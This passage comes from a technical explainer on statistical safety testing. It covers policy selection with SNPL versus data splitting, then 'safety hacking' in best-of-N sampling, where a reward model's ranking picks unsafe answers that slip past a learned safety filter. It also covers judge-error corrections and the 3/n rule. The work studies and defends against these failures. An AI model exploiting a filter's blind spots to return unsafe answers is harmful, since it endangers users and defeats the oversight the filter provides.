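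If so, the company didn't need noise. It could have drawn ten policies at random before looking at the 13,000 records and tested them all with an ordinary union bound. Under a normal approximation, the upper bound would then be 2.58 standard errors above the measured value, compared with 2.65 for SNPL. Better still, it could have picked the ten most promising policies using the other 1.2 million records. The study didn't test either option.

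Building the list used most of the records and left about 1% for the safety test, so the data were already split once. SNPL avoids only a second split. Leaving more data for the test would have made the effects easier to detect with any of the methods.

### When safe improvements are rare

Cho and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 records and much clearer differences between the policies. They used lists of three lengths and the large-sample bounds, and no method made an error.

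| Method | New policy returned, 2,500 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 500 candidates | Average gain, 2,500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for the search | 51% | 51% | 47% | 0.051 |
| Split, 50% for the search | 40% | 38% | 40% | 0.040 |
| Split, 75% for the search | 21% | 22% | 21% | 0.018 |
| Union bound | 54% | 54% | 63% | 0.036 |
| SNPL | 20% | 23% | 19% | 0.024 |

Here SNPL found an improvement less than half as often as the best alternative. Cho and colleagues say SNPL's current settings are meant for noisier data and plan to look for better ones. The results are also consistent with a randomly chosen short list, which would succeed about 20% of the time if about 2% of the policies passed.

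The three splits differ because the search required its policy to pass on the search data, with an interval based on the size of that sample. When the search has 25% of the data, this interval is √3 times as wide as the test's, which is equivalent to an inflation factor of about 1.73. With 50% the factor is 1, and with 75% it is 0.58. For a single constraint with no selection optimism, the formula from the regression problem predicts pass rates of 68%, 50% and 32%. The observed rates are in the same order but lower, as expected when the search compares hundreds of policies. Both studies therefore compared SNPL with splits that had little or no deliberate margin. Doubling the predicted interval, as the tutorial does, might have narrowed the gap in the text-message study.

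### Noise or a split?

SNPL needs so much noise partly because its definition of stability covers every possible data set. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2020) requires stability only for likely data sets. For 100 independent candidates, one choice of settings gives a 90% interval that extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the winner's measurement, compared with 3.29 under a union bound. The noise has a standard deviation of about 10 standard errors, which is far less than SNPL's but still enough to make the choice nearly random unless one candidate is far ahead, as in the last row of the table on noise.

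In simulations that required choosing one of 50 to 200 variables using only 50 observations, their method chose more accurately than a split that gave intervals of about the same width. They note that splitting is especially wasteful when only a few records carry the relevant information. Splitting may also be impossible if the records depend on one another, a case that their method can handle but SNPL's correction can't.

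*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs less noise because it calculates how the noisy choice affects the winner's measurement, instead of relying on a worst-case bound. The user decides how much selection quality to give up, and that determines the amount of noise. In the paper's example with normally distributed data, the noisy choice was almost as good as one made from all the data without noise. Choosing on half the data was clearly worse, although the intervals were of similar length. This example is better evidence for adding noise than the text-message study because it measures the quality of the choice directly. For a single constraint, a designer could use the upper end of such an interval in a safety test.

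Noise also has an advantage when an analyst goes back to the same data many times, though SNPL makes its choice in one round. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds with splitting, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with noise. However, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proven bounds for noise beat splitting only when both the data set and the number of rounds are large. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends noise for many rounds, and splitting or the reusable holdout for few.

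Splitting the data also gives a guarantee for any search method, whereas adding noise gives one only if the selection procedure has been proved stable.

The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also makes the choice steadier, but keeps the split. It finds several policies that do almost equally well on the search data. Where these disagree about a person, it keeps the existing policy's decision, so the new policy changes only the decisions on which the evidence is fairly clear. It prepares five such candidates, from bold to cautious, and tests them in turn on the held-out data at δ/5 each. In simulations with δ = 0.05, at most 5% of runs returned a policy worse than the existing one. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than the two versions of the 2015 algorithm by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. With 500 or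 fewer, simply testing the policy that scored best on the search data worked better. The comparison didn't include SNPL.

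## Picking the best of many answers with an imperfect safety filter

The company in the text-message study chose a policy once, before using it. A chatbot can make a new choice for every prompt by writing N answers and returning the one a reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, improves answers without further training. Developers often add a safety filter, a second learned model that removes answers it rates as unsafe. The system then returns the highest-scoring remaining answer, or no answer if the filter removes them all.

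Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study how often such a system returns an unsafe answer. They define safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the learned filter but breaks the true safety constraint, which can happen without an attacker. Returning no answer doesn't count as safety hacking, much as No Solution Found counts as safe in a Seldonian algorithm.

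### How 0.6% becomes 44%

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the filter passes 5% of the unsafe answers and 95% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 answers, 5 unsafe and 855 safe ones pass, so if the system returned a random passing answer, it would be unsafe about 0.6% of the time.

But unsafe survivors may score highest, for example because they give the detailed instructions the user asked for. If they always score highest, the system returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one survivor is unsafe. With k survivors, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.0058)^k, which is 6% for 10 survivors and 44% for 100.

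| How unsafe survivors score | 1 survivor | 10 survivors | 100 survivors | 1,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always above safe ones | 0.6% | 6% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Like the best of five safe ones | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| The same as safe ones | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Always below safe ones | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter is equally good in all four rows. When scores are unrelated to safety, every answer that passes the filter is equally likely to be picked, so generating more answers doesn't change the risk. The risk grows only when the score favours unsafe answers, meaning the objective conflicts with the constraint. In the second row the conflict is milder, and the risk levels off at just under five times its starting value.

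A filter that catches 95% of unsafe answers would be unusually good. *RealGuard* (2026), which compares many such filters on five sets of test answers, reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the harmful answers and the best filter caught 86%. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that their own filter missed 19.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones. With those error rates, 2.5% of the answers that passed the filter in the example would be unsafe. If unsafe answers always scored higher than safe ones, the system would return an unsafe answer 22% of the time when 10 answers passed and 92% of the time when 100 did.

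The risk also varies between prompts. If 99% of the answers to a dangerous prompt are unsafe, the original filter passes about one answer in 17, and 84% of those that pass are unsafe, whatever their scores. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more false passes among answers to problems that had needed many attempts. A system that keeps writing answers until one passes is therefore least reliable on prompts where the filter rejects almost every answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that repeated attempts can't lower a checker's rate of false passes. In their programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

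### Why the top scores matter most

The main theorem by Wachi and colleagues bounds the risk for any N. For some score t, let A be the probability that a single new answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If none of the N answers is a safe survivor above t and at least one is an unsafe survivor above t, the system must return an unsafe answer. The risk is therefore at least

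(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

The first term is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t. The second is the probability that no survivor, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The same kind of argument with safe and unsafe swapped gives an upper bound. If 1% of all answers are unsafe survivors that outscore every possible safe answer, then A = 0 and B = 0.01 for a suitable t, and the risk is at least 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

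A second theorem shows that the risk approaches 100% as N grows without limit if the threshold t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe survivors above it, N·A, goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·B, goes to infinity. This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average. If a share ε of all answers are unsafe survivors that outscore every safe one, about 3/ε answers are enough for a 95% risk. A better filter lowers ε, so more answers are needed to reach that risk, but it can still be reached.

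Average scores can be misleading here. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study right and wrong answers instead of safe and unsafe ones. They show that if scores are normally distributed and wrong answers have a wider spread, a wrong answer eventually wins even though right answers score higher on average. The turning point is at roughly

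N = exp( d² / (2s²) )

where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If d = 1, the turning point is about 7 answers for s = 0.5 and about 3,000 for s = 0.25. This estimate ignores how common right and wrong answers are. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the resulting rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems.

### Simulated answers and real ones

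Wachi and colleagues first simulated answers of which 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and 60% failed. Among the answers that passed, safe ones had a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the errors were equally small for both kinds, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32, because safe answers then nearly always scored higher.

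They then took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and Beaver, the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF, ranked those that passed. They counted an answer as unsafe if a separate classifier from HarmBench labelled it unsafe. They repeated the experiment with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, ShieldGemma. The last two columns of the table divide the unsafe answers at N = 256 by cause.

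| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is the most informative because only the ranking differed, while the answers, the filter and the safety labels were identical. The ranking determined whether choosing from more answers (a larger N) made the system more dangerous or safer. With Beaver, the reward model's scores kept rising with N, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which penalised unsafe and useless answers, got worse.

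The percentages leave out cases where no answer passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, that happened 14% of the time at N = 1 and 1% at N = 256. If these cases are counted as safe, the risk rises from about 10% to 15%, a larger increase than the table shows.

The increases are still far smaller than in the simulation, and the theorem for unlimited N doesn't show how high the risk would go with these models. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, as Wachi and colleagues acknowledge. Some answers counted as unsafe may have been harmless, and selection could favour the answers that the classifier gets wrong.

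### Weakening the ranking

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose, constrained pessimistic sampling, picks a survivor at random but favours high scores. It first clips extreme scores to a range of width R. Each survivor then gets the weight

max( 0, (score − λ) / β )

where λ makes the weights average 1, and a larger β makes them more equal. (This β isn't the cap from conformal policy control, although it has a similar effect.) No survivor can be more than 1 + R/β times as likely to win as it would be in an equal draw.

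With R = 4 and β = 1, as in the simulation, that factor is 5. If 0.6% of survivors are unsafe, the risk is therefore at most 2.9% for any N. Wachi and colleagues' stated bound gives 16% for the same case. The tighter bound follows from a step in their proof and is lower than the stated one whenever unsafe survivors are rare.

In the simulation, this method kept the risk between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, and the true quality stayed near 0.79. With β = 0.02, it came closer to always picking the top-scoring answer, and the risk reached 15% at N = 8,192. The method doesn't remove unsafe answers that pass the filter, and it weakens the effect of a ranking that favours safe answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

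Chittepu and colleagues instead change the score. They multiply each answer's predicted harm by a Lagrange multiplier, which they estimate from a small calibration set, and subtract the result from the answer's score. This worked best among the methods they tested that don't retrain the chatbot, and it came close to fine-tuning. But the harm predictions come from a learned model, so a search through many answers will favour those whose harm the model underestimates.

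### Sampling error and measurement error

Confidence bounds allow for sampling error, which arises because a test covers only some of the cases. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases tested. Measurement error arises because the measure is wrong about some cases, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Selection optimism comes from sampling error, so testing on fresh data reveals it. A filter's blind spots are measurement error, so they remain when the filter is applied to fresh answers.

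A developer who uses the same filter to measure harm in the answers that the system returns will always get 0%, because the system never returns an answer that the filter rejects. In the example with 100 survivors, the true rate could be 44%. Testing a million answers would still give 0%, with a very narrow confidence interval.

A separate judge also makes errors. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a language model's safety judgements with people's on 500 answers. People rated 186 as unsafe. The model missed 3 of these and flagged 43 of the 314 they rated safe, so it put the unsafe share at 45% instead of 37%. A sample ten times as large would probably have shown about the same gap.

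People's labels on a small sample can correct for this. If the judge flags a share s of harmful answers and a share h of harmless ones, then

true harmful share = (flagged share − h) / (s − h)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and h. In one of its examples, making the interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judgements from the model.

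In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a safety test. They convert a limit α on harmful answers into a limit of h + (s − h)α on flagged answers, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a limit of 10% harmful answers becomes about 22% flagged answers, before the margin. They use a model as judge because human labels are expensive and slow to collect in large numbers.

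These corrections fail if selection changes the judge's error rates. The filter in the example catches 95% of unsafe answers in general but none of the unsafe answers the system returns. Another judge trained on similar data may miss many of the same answers. The human labels should therefore cover answers the system has selected.

### Testing the whole procedure

A held-out test still works if the developer treats the whole procedure, including the chatbot, the filter, the reward model and N, as the solution θ. The developer fixes all of these, draws fresh prompts of the kind users send, and runs the procedure on each. People label the answers it returns, and the safety test works as it did for a single chatbot. If the procedure returns no answer, that counts as harmless. With 400 prompts and N = 100, the system has to write 40,000 answers, but people have to label at most 400.

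The test must use the same N as deployment. In the example where unsafe survivors always win, the procedure meets a 10% limit with 10 survivors but exceeds it with 100. Testing only the largest N isn't enough, because the risk can fall as N grows, as it did with Skywork. To choose between several values of N, a developer can divide δ among them. *SAFER* (2025), a method that returns a set of filtered answers instead of one, likewise calibrates its filter with the number of samples per question that it will use later.

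A filter that rejects everything would pass the test, as would an algorithm that always returns NSF, so the developer should also check how often the procedure returns an answer.

### Rare harms and the 3/n rule

The number of labels needed depends on how rare the harm has to be. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if none of the n answers is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

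*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they hadn't yet seen, provided n was above 30. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If none of 520 prompts produces harm, the true rate of harm could still be 0.57%.

The rule also rejects the chatbot that gave no harmful answers among 400 and passed the t test for a 0.1% limit, because the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is now 0.75%. To pass, it would need about 3,000 answers with none harmful, compared with 1.5 million under Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives Kaur's figures for three limits, with labelling times that assume two minutes per answer.

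| Limit on harmful answers | Answers needed if none is harmful | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

These are minimum sizes, and a safe procedure can easily fail with them. If its true rate of harmful answers is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing none in the test. One harmful answer raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so passing would require over 50% more labels.

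Similar prompts also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Kaur gives the example of test prompts written in groups of 25, each group from one template, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in a group. They provide only about 29% as much information as independent prompts, so 520 of them are equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to 2%.

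When the score favours unsafe answers, a developer can find a rare harm with far fewer labels by testing the whole procedure rather than single answers. Suppose that, for every prompt, one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores all the safe ones. A developer who labels single answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one like this. With N = 1,000, the whole procedure returns such an answer 63% of the time, so labelling three of its outputs gives the same chance.
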